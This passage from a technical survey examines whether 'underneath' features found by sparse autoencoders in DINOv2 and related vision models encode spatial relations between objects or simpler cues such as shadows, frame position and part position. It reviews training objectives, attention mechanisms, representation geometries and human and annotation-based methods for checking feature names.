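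A one-patch shift moves the cup and the table together, so the cup is still under the table and a relational feature should fire on the same patches. It would score low, even though it depends on a second object. A feature for bellies or shadows would also score low. A feature that fires on the lower half of the frame would move by at most one row relative to the content, for a score of about 0.05 or less. The score would be low under all four readings, so the method cannot distinguish between them.

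The score measures stability rather than locality. An "Elsewhere" feature could well follow the same background patches through the shift and look local, although RISE shows that it depends on a distant animal. Masking would be more useful for the "underneath" cluster. If a feature fires on a zebra's belly, hiding the grass, the back and the belly in turn would show which of them it depends on.

### Shadows, borders and ground contact

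DINOv2 has many features that could fire near the underside of an object without comparing two objects. Fel and colleagues tested the 100 features most relevant to depth with five image manipulations: a median filter that suppresses shadows, a general blur, a filter that keeps only fine detail, edge enhancement and geometric warping. One group of features responded mainly to the median filter, as they expected shadow detectors to. This makes it plausible that the "underneath" features respond to an object's surroundings, such as its shadow. The same test would suit those features, because erasing the shadow below a zebra should weaken a shadow feature much more than a belly feature.

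Fel and colleagues found that the border features used for segmentation trace outlines in a similar way on things as different as animal ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. A border separates an object from whatever is next to it, so these features probably depend on neighbouring patches, but they don't require any particular arrangement. When Fel and colleagues plotted the top 500 segmentation features in two dimensions, the points formed an arc, while 500 random features formed no visible shape. They don't say what changes along the arc. If the features were ordered by which side of the object the border is on, one stretch of the arc would consist of "bottom of" features.

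*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) compares vision models using one dictionary of 6,144 features, trained on DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from images paired with text) and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. At each training step, the encoder for one randomly chosen model produces a code, and three separate decoders reconstruct the activations of all three models from it. This pushes each feature to represent the same thing in every model.

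To find features that belong to one model, they used the firing entropy. If $p^{(i)}_k$ is the share of feature $k$'s firings that come from model $i$, then

$$\text{FE}_k = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p^{(i)}_k \log p^{(i)}_k$$

A feature's entropy is 1 when all three models activate it equally often, about 0.63 when two do so and the third never does, and 0 when only one does. More than a thousand features had an entropy at or near 1, and few were below 0.2. Several of the low-entropy features came from DINOv2 and concerned perspective, depth and shape.

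| Feature | Models | Where it fires | Nearest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converging lines | DINOv2 | Edges and surfaces that run towards a vanishing point | Surroundings |
| Angled views, one left and one right | DINOv2 | Scenes seen at an angle or tilt | None of the four, since it concerns the viewpoint |
| Objects at several depths | DINOv2 | Groups of objects at different distances | Possibly relation, but in depth |
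| Uphill surfaces | DINOv2 | Sloping backgrounds | Surroundings |
| Top faces | DINOv2 | The upper face of box-shaped objects | Part position |
| Ground contact | All three | Where objects touch the ground | Surroundings, part position or relation |

The feature for top faces is the closest parallel to "bottom of". It suggests that DINOv2 can represent an upper or lower part across different objects, although the top of a box also has a recognisable look. Thasarathan and colleagues think such features come from DINOv2's training, which requires the model to match different crops of an image and fill in masked patches. They did not test this by changing the training.

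The ground contact feature, listed under "object interactions", is the best candidate for a relation here because contact involves two things. But the feature could equally respond to feet and wheels, or to the dark line where an object meets the floor. Testing it on a picture of the same feet slightly above the ground would help to tell which. Since the feature appears in all three models, it gives no reason to think that learning without labels produces it.

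All of these descriptions come from looking at heatmaps of the images that most activate each feature. The features may also depend on the joint training. Only 26 per cent of the dictionary's features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5 in a separate SAE trained on DINOv2. Thasarathan and colleagues infer that joint training finds features that separate training may miss. But ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds also differ in the features they learn, and the baseline in this comparison was random vectors rather than a second SAE, so the low overlap may not be due to joint training.

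### The claim about "spatial relationships" in DINOv3

Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) make a more direct claim in the introduction to *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, where they write that SAEs "rediscover segmentation classes and spatial relationships" without access to labels. If an experiment confirmed this, it would strongly support the relational reading, at least in DINOv3.

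They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the patch tokens of DINOv3 and tested them on labelled images. For each label, they looked for the one feature whose coefficient $z_i$ best predicted whether a patch had that label ($y = 1$) or not ($y = 0$):

$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b) - (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. The search covers every feature $i$, along with a weight $w$ and an offset $b$ for each.

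The labels came from two datasets. ADE20K supplied 150 classes, such as "person" and "toilet", and FishVista supplied ten fish body parts, including the head, eye and dorsal fin. No experiment in the main text uses a label like "under" or "left of", or compares two arrangements of the same objects. The results support the sentence's claim about segmentation classes but don't test its claim about spatial relationships.

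The fish images are the most relevant to the question, because a dorsal fin is on the animal's back. The best type of SAE found a feature with an average precision of at least 0.3 for nine of the ten parts (a perfect ranking of patches would score 1). This shows that DINOv3 has features for parts, which the part-position reading requires. But a dorsal fin also has its own shape, and Stevens and colleagues describe the fish images as more uniform than those in ADE20K, so part, appearance and place in the frame may be correlated.

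On ADE20K, the same type of SAE reached the threshold for only 45 per cent of the classes, so more than half of these ordinary categories had no single feature that was even a moderately good match. The fish parts that covered more patches were also easier to recover. The model might therefore represent a relation that holds for few patches even if the dictionary has no feature for it, so failing to find an "under" feature would be weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

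The search would work for relations. Someone could mark every patch that belongs to an object under another object and look for the feature that best predicts the mark. The marked patches would have to include objects high in the frame, and the unmarked ones undersides of objects that aren't under anything. Otherwise, the best predictor could be a feature for low position in the frame or for undersides.

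### The bottom of an arch

The dictionaries so far assume that a feature is a single direction. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a 2026 post from the interpretability company Goodfire, drop this assumption. A block-sparse featurizer groups directions into blocks of, for example, 16, and each block spans a subspace. It rebuilds an activation from a few blocks:

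$$a \approx \sum_{b \in S} z_b D_b$$

The matrix $D_b$ holds the directions of block $b$, and the vector $z_b$ holds one coordinate per direction. In the basic version, the set $S$ contains the blocks with the longest $z_b$. The length of $z_b$ indicates how strongly the block is active, and the individual coordinates can encode which variant of the feature is present.

Fel and colleagues trained featurizers of this kind on DINOv3. Although each block could use 16 dimensions, few used more than about four, and the average over 32,000 blocks was between two and four. One block fires on arches in both viaducts and church arcades. Tokens from the foot of an arch lie at one end of the region the block occupies and tokens from the top lie at the other, with a smooth change between them.

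An SAE would probably split this region among several features. Suppose, for example, that the tokens lie on a quarter circle, with the foot of the arch at (1, 0), the top at (0, 1) and the parts between them at $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. An SAE feature that points along (1, 0) and has a threshold of 0.8 fires only where $\cos\theta > 0.8$, that is, at angles below 37 degrees. If the angle grows evenly with height, that is the lowest 41 per cent of the arch. Anyone looking at its heatmaps would call it "bottom of an arch", though it covers only part of a feature for position along the arch. Other SAE features would cover the middle and the top.

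There is good evidence that slicing happens. In artificial data with known curved shapes, Fel and colleagues found that a standard SAE recovered the shapes poorly, even with the best set of its directions chosen for each shape. They also showed curves at different angles to InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Single neurons and SAE features each covered part of the range of angles, while one block followed the whole rotation.

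The "bottom of" features in DINOv2 could be slices of this kind, which is consistent with their description as active on "the lower regions of objects". But the published cluster links birds, zebras, felines and airplanes, whereas the arch block covers only arches. If each kind of object had its own block and the blocks pointed in unrelated directions, their lower ends would not form a cluster. So either one block must cover many kinds of object, or the blocks must share a direction that represents "low". Fel and colleagues don't report a comparison between the lower ends of different blocks, and their results are for DINOv3, which handles position differently from DINOv2.

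The arch block also may not track height. The edge of an arch is nearly vertical at the foot and nearly horizontal at the top, so a block that encoded the direction of the edge would show the same smooth change. Comparing the two sides of an arch would help distinguish height from edge direction, because the sides match in height but curve in opposite directions. A picture of a viaduct reflected in a river would separate height from which part of the arch is shown, since the top of each reflected arch is its lowest point in the picture.

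Whichever of these the block encodes, it describes one arch, not an arrangement of two objects. Another block in DINOv3 fires on hands that hold something, which involves a second object, but its coordinates vary from the wrist to the fingertips. For a block to encode "under", its coordinates on a cup would have to change when the cup moves from the tabletop to the floor below, even though the cup looks the same.

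## Theory: how a relation could be encoded without labels

The dictionary studies found no feature that clearly depends on one object being below another. That is more surprising if DINOv2's training rewards a network for encoding the relation and if nothing simpler would produce the same "underneath" cluster.

### The training objective

Each step of DINOv2's training combines the two tasks described earlier, matching crops and filling in masked patches. As Oquab and colleagues describe it, a step works roughly like this:

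1. The program cuts crops of different sizes from an image. Large crops are 224 pixels on a side, or 16 by 16 patches, and small ones are 98 pixels, or 7 by 7.
2. The student and the teacher process different crops. In each, a small extra network called a head converts the class token into scores for 128,000 learned reference points, called prototypes. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A balancing step on the teacher's side keeps the whole batch from landing on a few prototypes.
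3. The image-level loss compares the student's probabilities $p_s$ with the teacher's, $p_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\sum p_t \log p_s$$

4. For each patch $i$ that is masked in the student's input, another head scores the student's token, and its counterpart scores the token of the teacher, which sees the patch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\sum_i p_{t,i} \log p_{s,i}$$

5. The student's weights change so as to reduce both losses, and the teacher's running average follows.

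The student is trained to match the teacher's outputs, not pixels or labels. Representing "under" in its output doesn't lower the student's loss unless the teacher already encodes the relation, and the teacher's weights are only an average of the student's earlier weights. The student would therefore have to learn the relation first because it helps predict something else.

Oquab and colleagues also trained a model without the masking task. Including the task raised the score for outlining objects in ADE20K from 44.2 to 47.1 and ImageNet accuracy from 85.3 to 85.8 per cent. Masking improves the patch tokens, but outlining only requires the right class for each patch, so the gain doesn't show whether the tokens encode relations.

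A further loss term, called KoLeo, spreads out the features of the images in a batch. If $d_i$ is the distance from image $i$'s features to the nearest others among $n$ images, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log d_i$$

This penalises nearly identical features for different pictures, so it could reward a model for encoding arrangement if two pictures of the same cup and table differed only in where the cup stood. But in real photographs the wallpaper or lighting usually differs too, and encoding that would separate the pictures just as well.

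### Filling in a patch under an aeroplane

Suppose the mask hides a patch just below the fuselage of a parked aeroplane, and the teacher assigns that patch to a prototype for landing gear. A student that ignores the surrounding patches can only base its prediction on how common landing gear is. If it gives that prototype a probability of 0.05, its loss is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. A student that uses the fuselage might give it 0.6, for a loss of about 0.5. The student also needs the direction, because a hidden patch above the fuselage is more likely to show sky or the tail fin. Masked prediction therefore rewards a network for combining what nearby patches show with where they lie relative to the gap. This follows from the loss that Oquab and colleagues use, although they don't make the argument themselves.

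There is weaker reason to think a network also learns a general relation. It can learn that landing gear is found under aeroplanes and grass under zebras as two separate associations, with no shared representation of "under". It may not need the fuselage to predict hidden landing gear if the neighbouring patches show a wheel and some tarmac. When the whole image is visible, as it is when researchers extract features, the landing gear's own pixels are enough to identify it.

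The mid-sized model in which the cluster appeared may never have had to fill in a hidden patch. Oquab and colleagues trained their largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, as described above. They made the smaller ones by distillation, training each to reproduce the outputs of the large, frozen model, and they removed the masking for this. If the version with register tokens was made the same way, the mid-sized model would have learned the relation only to the extent that the relation affected the large model's outputs.

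### Do random crops make image position unreliable?

If a zebra's belly lies 60 per cent of the way down a photograph, it is 20 per cent of the way down a crop of the lower half and 86 per cent of the way down a crop of the top 70 per cent. The class tokens for the two crops have to yield the same output, so the image-level loss discourages the network from encoding where in the crop the belly lies. In both crops, however, the belly is below the back and above the grass. Cropping may therefore push the model away from encoding image position and towards encoding relations, but this example does not prove that it does.

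The inference has several gaps. The image-level loss acts on the class token, whereas the "underneath" features activate on patch tokens. In the masking task, both networks receive the same crop, so a patch's position is the same for both and remains a useful clue. Cropping never turns a picture upside down, so patches near the bottom of a crop are still more likely to show ground than patches near the top. DINOv2 does retain features for image position. The loss of precise coordinates in its last layers is consistent with the argument, but it would also occur if the coordinates were not useful in those layers.

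Cropping can also discourage a model from encoding a relation. If the teacher's crop shows a cup under a table and the student's shows only the cup, the student can match the teacher's output only to the extent that the table is predictable from the cup. Over many images, this should make the class token less likely to encode relations to objects that crops often cut off. Any crop that contains an object's underside shows what the underside looks like, so cropping favours encoding the position of parts at least as much as relations.

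### How attention could compute the relation

Whatever the training rewards, a vision transformer is certainly able to compute a relation like "under". In symbols, if an attention head gives patch $q$ the score $s_{pq}$ when it updates patch $p$, and $v_q$ is the value it computes from patch $q$, then

$$\alpha_{pq} = \frac{e^{s_{pq}}}{\sum_{q'} e^{s_{pq'}}}, \qquad \text{output}_p = \sum_q \alpha_{pq} v_q$$

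A picture one patch wide and four patches high shows, from top to bottom, a wall, a tabletop, a cup and the floor. Because each place in the grid has its own position vector, an attention head can learn to give a score of 4 to the patch directly above and 0 to the other three. The patch above then gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4+3) = 0.948$, and the others get 0.017 each. The value is 1 for patches that show an object and 0 for wall and floor. For the cup, the output is 0.948 from the tabletop plus 0.017 from the cup, or 0.965. If the cup and the tabletop swap places, the patch above the cup is wall, and the output drops to 0.035.

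| Patch | Directly above it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Cup under a table | Tabletop | 0.97 |
| Cup on a table | Wall | 0.03 |
| Lower half of a vase with nothing over it | Upper half of the vase | 0.97 |

So a single head can make a patch's token depend on vertical order. But as the last row of the table shows, the head detects any patch with some object above it, which is not yet a relation between objects. Such patches include all of a zebra except its top edge, as well as the first row of grass beneath it. On a heatmap, this could easily be mistaken for a feature that highlights the lower regions of objects. To separate the cup from the vase, the network also has to check that the patch above belongs to a different object, for example in the MLP that follows or in a later head. It would need further heads for objects that are several rows apart.

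The head also needs precise positions. If a token encoded only its height $r$, the part of the score that varies with $q$ would have the form

$$s_{pq} = (c + d\,r_p)\,r_q$$

For any patch $p$, this is a straight line in $r_q$, so the head could favour the top or bottom of the picture, but never the patch just above $p$. In DINOv2, precise coordinates are available up to about the eighth layer, and Fel and colleagues suggest that early attention depends on them. Comparing two objects also requires tokens that encode objects, and such tokens develop with depth. The relation is therefore most likely to arise in the middle layers. This would fit intervention studies in which vision transformers process objects first and relations afterwards.

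### A cheaper route: regularities of photographs

The "underneath" features could also have formed without the model comparing patches. Gravity keeps most objects on the ground, light usually comes from above, and photographers hold the camera level and centre their subject. As a result, an object's underside tends to lie in the lower half of the frame, next to the ground and a shadow, along a roughly horizontal edge.

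To see how this could produce a cluster, suppose that the token for a zebra's belly is the sum of a zebra vector of length 1 and an "underside" vector of length $\lambda$, and that a bird's underside and an aeroplane's are built in the same way. If the object vectors and the underside vector are all perpendicular, the cosine between two undersides is

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2}$$

The zebra's back has the same zebra vector as its belly, but an equally long "upper side" vector instead of the "underside" vector. The cosine between the belly and the back is therefore $1/(1+\lambda^2)$. When $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the belly is closer to the undersides of birds and aeroplanes than to the rest of the zebra.

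The underside vector could combine several cues. Suppose that it is the sum of four perpendicular parts, for height in the frame, nearby ground, shadow and edge direction, each with length 0.6. Then $\lambda^2 = 4 \times 0.36 = 1.44$, and the cosine is 0.59 between two undersides but 0.41 between belly and back. With only one of the four parts, the values would be 0.26 and 0.74, and the belly would be grouped with the rest of the zebra. Several weak regularities can therefore produce a cluster that none of them would produce alone. If the cluster arose this way, no single cue would explain it.

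This account isn't specific to DINOv2, but DINOv2's training may have strengthened the effect. Oquab and colleagues started from 1.2 billion web images and picked those that resembled curated collections such as ImageNet and Google Landmarks, in which a single subject often fills the middle of the picture. The patch-level loss also softly assigns tokens to prototypes, and patches that look alike and have similar surroundings will tend to share prototypes. Fel and colleagues list leftover position encoding, biases in the training data and local geometric primitives as possible causes of the features that fire only along one edge of the frame. The "underneath" features could have the same causes.

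This account is simpler than the relational one because it requires no attention head that attends to the patches above and no check that two patches belong to different objects. It also explains why the cluster would include a zebra on open grassland. It can be tested, because it predicts that the features should not activate on the rim of the hanging mug in the hypothetical photograph of a kitchen wall.

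### Storing which object is on top

Even if a network computes the relation, it still has to store the result in a form from which later layers can recover which object is on top. Simple addition fails here, as it did for the duck and the capybara. If the cup is (1, 0, 0), the table is (0, 1, 0) and "under" is (0, 0, 1), the sum is (1, 1, 1) whether the cup is under the table or the table is under the cup, so later layers could not distinguish the two arrangements.

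The remedy $r = Ax + By$ from Wattenberg and Viégas distinguishes the lower object $x$ from the upper object $y$. Suppose the cup is (1, 0), the table is (0, 1), and $A$ writes into the first two of four places while $B$ writes into the last two. A cup under a table is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a table under a cup is (0, 1, 1, 0). The first place alone shows whether the cup is the lower object. Wattenberg and Viégas describe each matrix as a slot to which a network can write, and they compare this to attention, where each head adds transformed information from other tokens to a token's existing vector. They caution that the parallel isn't exact, partly because a head's output matrix has low rank and different heads aren't guaranteed to write in perpendicular directions.

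They survey several other mechanisms, which would look quite different in a dictionary:

| Mechanism | How it would store "cup under table" | What a dictionary trained on single tokens might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices | $Ax + By$ | One feature for each object in each role |
| Outer product | $xy^\top$, compressed to the size of a token | One feature for each ordered pair of objects |
| Pointer | The cup's token holds the position of the table's patch | Features for where the other patch lies |
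| Shared identifier | The two tokens hold matching vectors | Possibly nothing, since the vectors can be arbitrary |
| Difference | The cup's token minus the table's token | Nothing for the relation itself |

The shared identifier only records that the cup and the table belong together, so the network would still have to store their order another way. With outer products, the number of possible features grows as the square of the number of objects. A thousand kinds of object would give a million ordered pairs, far more than the 16,000 features in the dictionary that contained the cluster. An SAE might find "cup under table" but miss "cup under aeroplane" because pictures of it are too rare. Wattenberg and Viégas call information that a dictionary misses in this way "dark matter". They doubt that outer products map naturally onto deep learning architectures, and cite a search for them in CLIP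 that had largely negative results.

With matrices, the dictionary has the opposite problem. If a representation has the form $x + Ay$, and $x$ and $y$ draw on the same $m$ features, an SAE will probably find $2m$ features: each original $v_i$ and a copy, $Av_i$. Wattenberg and Viégas call the copies "echo" features. Someone browsing the dictionary might label an original "cup" and its echo "cup beneath something" without noticing that the matrix $A$ maps the first to the second.

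Echo features offer a relational explanation of the "underneath" cluster. The cluster could consist of the lower-role copies of the features for birds, zebras, felines and aeroplanes. But this explanation has a geometrical difficulty. Suppose that $A$ is a rotation, the standard case in the analysis by Wattenberg and Viégas. Rotations preserve angles, so

$$(Av_i)\cdot(Av_j) = v_i \cdot v_j$$

The copy for zebras would be no closer to the copy for aeroplanes than the original zebra feature is to the original aeroplane feature, so the copies would not cluster. For them to cluster, the lower role would have to add a vector $u$ that all the copies share, as in $Av_i + u$. This vector could represent "lower of two objects", but it could equally be the sum of weak cues from the previous example. If the cluster reflects closeness of direction, it is evidence for a shared component but doesn't help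 to identify that component's source.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural and suggest ways to test them. One is to look for a single linear transformation that pairs up many seemingly redundant features. For "underneath", this would mean fitting a matrix that maps the feature for each kind of object to its "underneath" counterpart, then checking whether the matrix also works for kinds left out of the fit. They also propose training dictionaries on the differences between tokens, in the hope of finding "relation features" that can't be found in any single token. Researchers have used probes to study whether vision models bind objects to their properties and places at all.

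### Sums of convex mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose another geometry, which they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. On this view, a token is a sum of contributions from a few groups of reference points, called archetypes. Within each group, the contribution is a point in the convex hull of the archetypes:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} z_i A_i$$

The rows of $A_i$ are the archetypes of group $i$, $z_i$ contains their weights, and $S$ is the small set of groups in use. The possible contributions of one group fill a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and the archetypes at its corners. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, hence the name. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a token might combine one mixture for the kind of animal, one for horizontal position, and one for depth.

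The idea comes partly from attention. Each head's output always lies in the convex hull of its value vectors, and the layer then adds the outputs of its heads. Fel and colleagues prove that the result lies in the Minkowski sum of these hulls. But the corners of these hulls are value vectors from a single image, whereas a dictionary of concepts needs corners that stay the same across images. The proof also doesn't cover the MLP that follows attention.

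They present their measurements on DINOv2 as preliminary. A straight line between two tokens soon leaves the region where real tokens lie, but a path of short steps between neighbouring tokens stays close to it. Using only about ten archetypes per image, they also rebuilt the tokens at least as accurately as an SAE did. This comparison favours the archetypes because they come from the image itself, while an SAE uses one dictionary for all images. It also used a single group of archetypes, so it didn't test whether tokens are sums over several groups.

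If the hypothesis is right, "underneath" would be a corner or a region and not a direction. Suppose that one group has just two archetypes, $t$ for the upper side of an object and $b$ for the underside. A zebra token would be

$$x = \text{zebra} + (1-w)\,t + w\,b$$

where $w$ lies between 0 and 1. Going from top to bottom moves the token along $b - t$, and the same holds for birds and aeroplanes, so an SAE could well find a shared feature. But the feature would have a natural maximum. At $w = 1$ the token can't become any more of an underside, and pushing it further along the direction would produce an activation unlike any that DINOv2 computes. With more corners, for example for left and right, no single direction would describe the group.

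Under this hypothesis, $w$ could depend on height in the frame, height within the zebra, or whether there is another object above, and the geometry would be the same. Different groups of archetypes can also add up to the same shape. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles but also of three line segments, so it is impossible to tell from the hexagon alone whether the model used two groups of three archetypes or three groups of two. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general when only a single layer's activations are available, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it. For the "underneath" features, that would mean checking whether the heads that contribute to them attend to patches above, and whether those patches belong to another object.

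### When features appear during training

If a model builds its feature for a relation from features for the objects, the relation feature should emerge later in training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, developed a way to track features through training. They trained a small vision transformer for 300 epochs (passes through ImageNet) and fitted SAEs to its class tokens at many epochs and in all twelve layers. They matched features across training by comparing how the features' activations ranked the same images. They counted a feature as class-specific if its activation for the second-highest class was less than half that for the highest.

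| Epoch | Active features counted | Class-specific | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

Most of the rise in the share came in the first hundred epochs. Features also moved between layers, mainly early in training and usually towards earlier layers. For any starting point, at most 4 per cent moved deeper. The deeper layers settled first and were the most stable. If "underneath" features behaved the same way, a relation that first became detectable in a late layer might end up in a middle one, where precise positions are still available.

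This is speculative, because the study didn't track spatial features. The class token has no position in the patch grid, so features such as "bottom of" would have to be tracked on patch tokens. The training also used class labels, so growth in class-specific features is unsurprising. Järve and colleagues list self-supervised training among the cases still to be studied.

Even so, the method could help decide between the accounts. Each place in the grid has its own position vector from the first training step, and shadows and edges are visible in the pixels, so features built on these cues could form early. A feature for one object being under another should form only after the network can tell objects apart. If someone repeated the analysis on patch tokens from a DINOv2-style model and the "underneath" features appeared before any object features, that would be strong evidence against the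 relational reading.

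## Evidence from annotated images and human observers

People usually name a feature after looking at heatmaps for the few images that activate it most strongly, often nine or ten. But a feature that compares two objects could produce the same heatmaps as one that adds up weak cues. In 2026, four research groups published methods for checking such names in vision models. None of them set out to test a spatial relation, so their results show how far to trust feature names in general but can't confirm or refute the name "underneath".

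### What the strongest images leave out

Suppose a feature's coefficient goes up by 1 for each of three cues: the patch is low in the frame, it shows an animal's belly, and there is ground next to it. The nine strongest images will show only patches with all three cues, where the coefficient is 3. The feature also fires on bare wall near the bottom of a picture, with a coefficient of 1, but an observer who sees only the top nine images won't find this out. If the feature fires on 10,000 images, that observer has seen fewer than one in a thousand of them.

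The images that activate a feature most strongly can also be unusual ones. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) had a multimodal language model label features from example images, then measured how well each label predicted the feature's activity on other images. For slides of tumour tissue, labels based on the most extreme images scored 63.6 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent for labels based on a random selection from everything above the 40th percentile of activation. For satellite images, the most extreme images scored 65.0 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for the best random selection above a percentile cutoff. On computer-generated faces the gap was less than one point. Meissen and colleagues give the example of a feature for pale staining, which may respond most strongly to slides with no tissue.

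Human observers are a further source of error. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which people saw five bird photographs that strongly excited a DINOv2 feature, with the activation marked across each picture, and were asked what the feature responded to. The paper describes the feature as focused on leafless branches, and many participants wrote something similar. But one wrote "the branches the bird sits in", and another mentioned the area surrounding the bird's body. These descriptions fit the pictures just as well, because most branches in a collection of bird photographs have a bird nearby. People readily see a picture as an arrangement of things, so they think of relational words whether or not the feature depends on the arrangement.

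### Matching features to labels

One remedy is to compare a feature with labels that people assigned beforehand. Network Dissection (2017) did this for four convolutional networks, an older type of vision model. It compared the places where each unit was active with regions that people had outlined in a collection of images called Broden, and ranked the models by how many units matched a label closely enough. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) call it the first framework they know of for comparing how interpretable different models are. Broden's labels cover colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, so a unit that responded to "under" would have received some other label, or none.

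Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, apply the idea to SAEs. For each label they look for the feature that fires on the right images, as measured by the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of images with the label among those on which the feature fires. Recall, $R$, is the share of images on which the feature fires among those with the label.

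Because an SAE may split one concept among several features, they also match small groups of features to a label. They pick the best feature, set aside the labelled images it covers, and look for another feature to cover the rest, usually stopping at three. The group counts as active if any of its features is active. This would work for "underneath" if the SAE had separate features for things under tables and things under bridges, but not if the relation showed up only when two features were active together, such as one for a cup and one for a tabletop overhead.

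Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2. Their labels covered 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and 80 kinds of everyday object, but no relations between objects. The SAEs also worked on class tokens, whereas the features in the "underneath" cluster fire on patches.

Some of the bird attributes do depend on part position, however. The group of features matched to one of these, "orange upperparts", captured the colour but not where on the bird it was. Klotz and colleagues looked at the four images that most activated the group, and three of the birds didn't have the label because the orange was on their undersides. For "sports ball", the best match responded to tennis scenes, including one without a visible ball. Similarly, the best match for "under" might respond to dining rooms rather than to the spatial relation.

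To catch such errors, Klotz and colleagues edited photographs so that one attribute changed or one kind of object disappeared, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's embeddings of birds, the match with the labels improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, but the response to the edits peaked at a smaller number and then fell sharply. A feature can therefore match a label well without depending on what the label describes. None of the edits moved an object to a new place.

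A fixed list of labels can only confirm names that are already on it. Chiaburu and colleagues avoid this by testing written explanations:

1. They divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid, and a captioning model describes the texture, shapes and colours in each square separately.
2. A language model receives the captions and the feature's activations for five of its strongest images, and writes a one-sentence explanation.
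3. Using this explanation and the captions of ten other images, five strong and five random, the language model predicts the activation in every square.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

For features of DINOv2, the average score ranged from 0.06 to 0.43, depending on the type of SAE and the set of images. Shuffling the captions in one set-up lowered the score to about zero, so the captions do carry relevant information. In the survey, the language model predicted the activations of the "branches" feature better than the 16 participants did on average (0.66 against 0.51). The score did not correlate strongly with any of the other measures that Chiaburu and colleagues computed, including the distance between features and real activations. RA-SAE's strong result on that distance is therefore not evidence that its features are easy to name correctly.

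An explanation can also score well while leaving something out. In a worked example, the language model explained one feature as responding to green vegetation. This explanation scored 0.76, even though one of the squares the model was given showed blue sky and clouds and had an activation of 6 out of 10, the same as for a leaf.

This method is very unlikely to produce the label "underneath", because the caption for a square that shows a cup doesn't mention the table in the square above. The squares are numbered, so a language model might detect that the activity is concentrated in the bottom rows, but the prompt suggests looking for a shape, texture, colour or object part. A relational feature would probably get a label describing the appearance of the lower objects, and a low score. Neither would be evidence that the feature isn't relational.

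### Asking people to point

A person looking at a whole picture can consider how its parts are arranged. Earlier studies usually showed participants images that excited a unit strongly and weakly, then asked which of two new images would excite it. Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this design by replacing the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for one model and 53.6 per cent for another, because they could rule out an image by working out what the unit did not respond to. For an "underneath" feature, participants might choose correctly just by noticing that it does not respond to open sky.

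Colin and colleagues therefore gave participants no options to choose between. Each participant saw a feature's nine strong images with heatmaps, along with a synthetic image made to excite it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people, for features of six vision transformers.

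The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new image. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share that are no hotter than the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which is taken as chance. If 60 per cent of the pixels are no hotter than average, a click at the 80th percentile scores 0.75. CLIP scored how well each description fitted small crops of the images that activated the feature most strongly, with chance at 0.19. A language model scored how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

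| Model | Clicks (× 100) | Description fits images | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained on class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Mid-sized, trained on class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

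DINOv2 has the highest confidence in the table but the lowest scores for clicks and agreement, so people felt surest about the features of the model where they were worst at predicting where a feature would appear. This is a reason to be wary of names for DINOv2 features that rest on someone's impression of the heatmaps, as "underneath" seems to. The name could still be right, since the scores are medians over many features and some features did much better. The study used newly trained TopK SAEs and did not include the cluster itself.

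Colin and colleagues selected features in a way that was unlikely to include a spatial relation. They took 559 ImageNet photographs and chose the three features that contributed most to classifying each one. Classification usually depends on what an object is rather than what it is under. They also excluded features that were active on more than 10 per cent of patches, which would remove any feature for the lower half of the frame.

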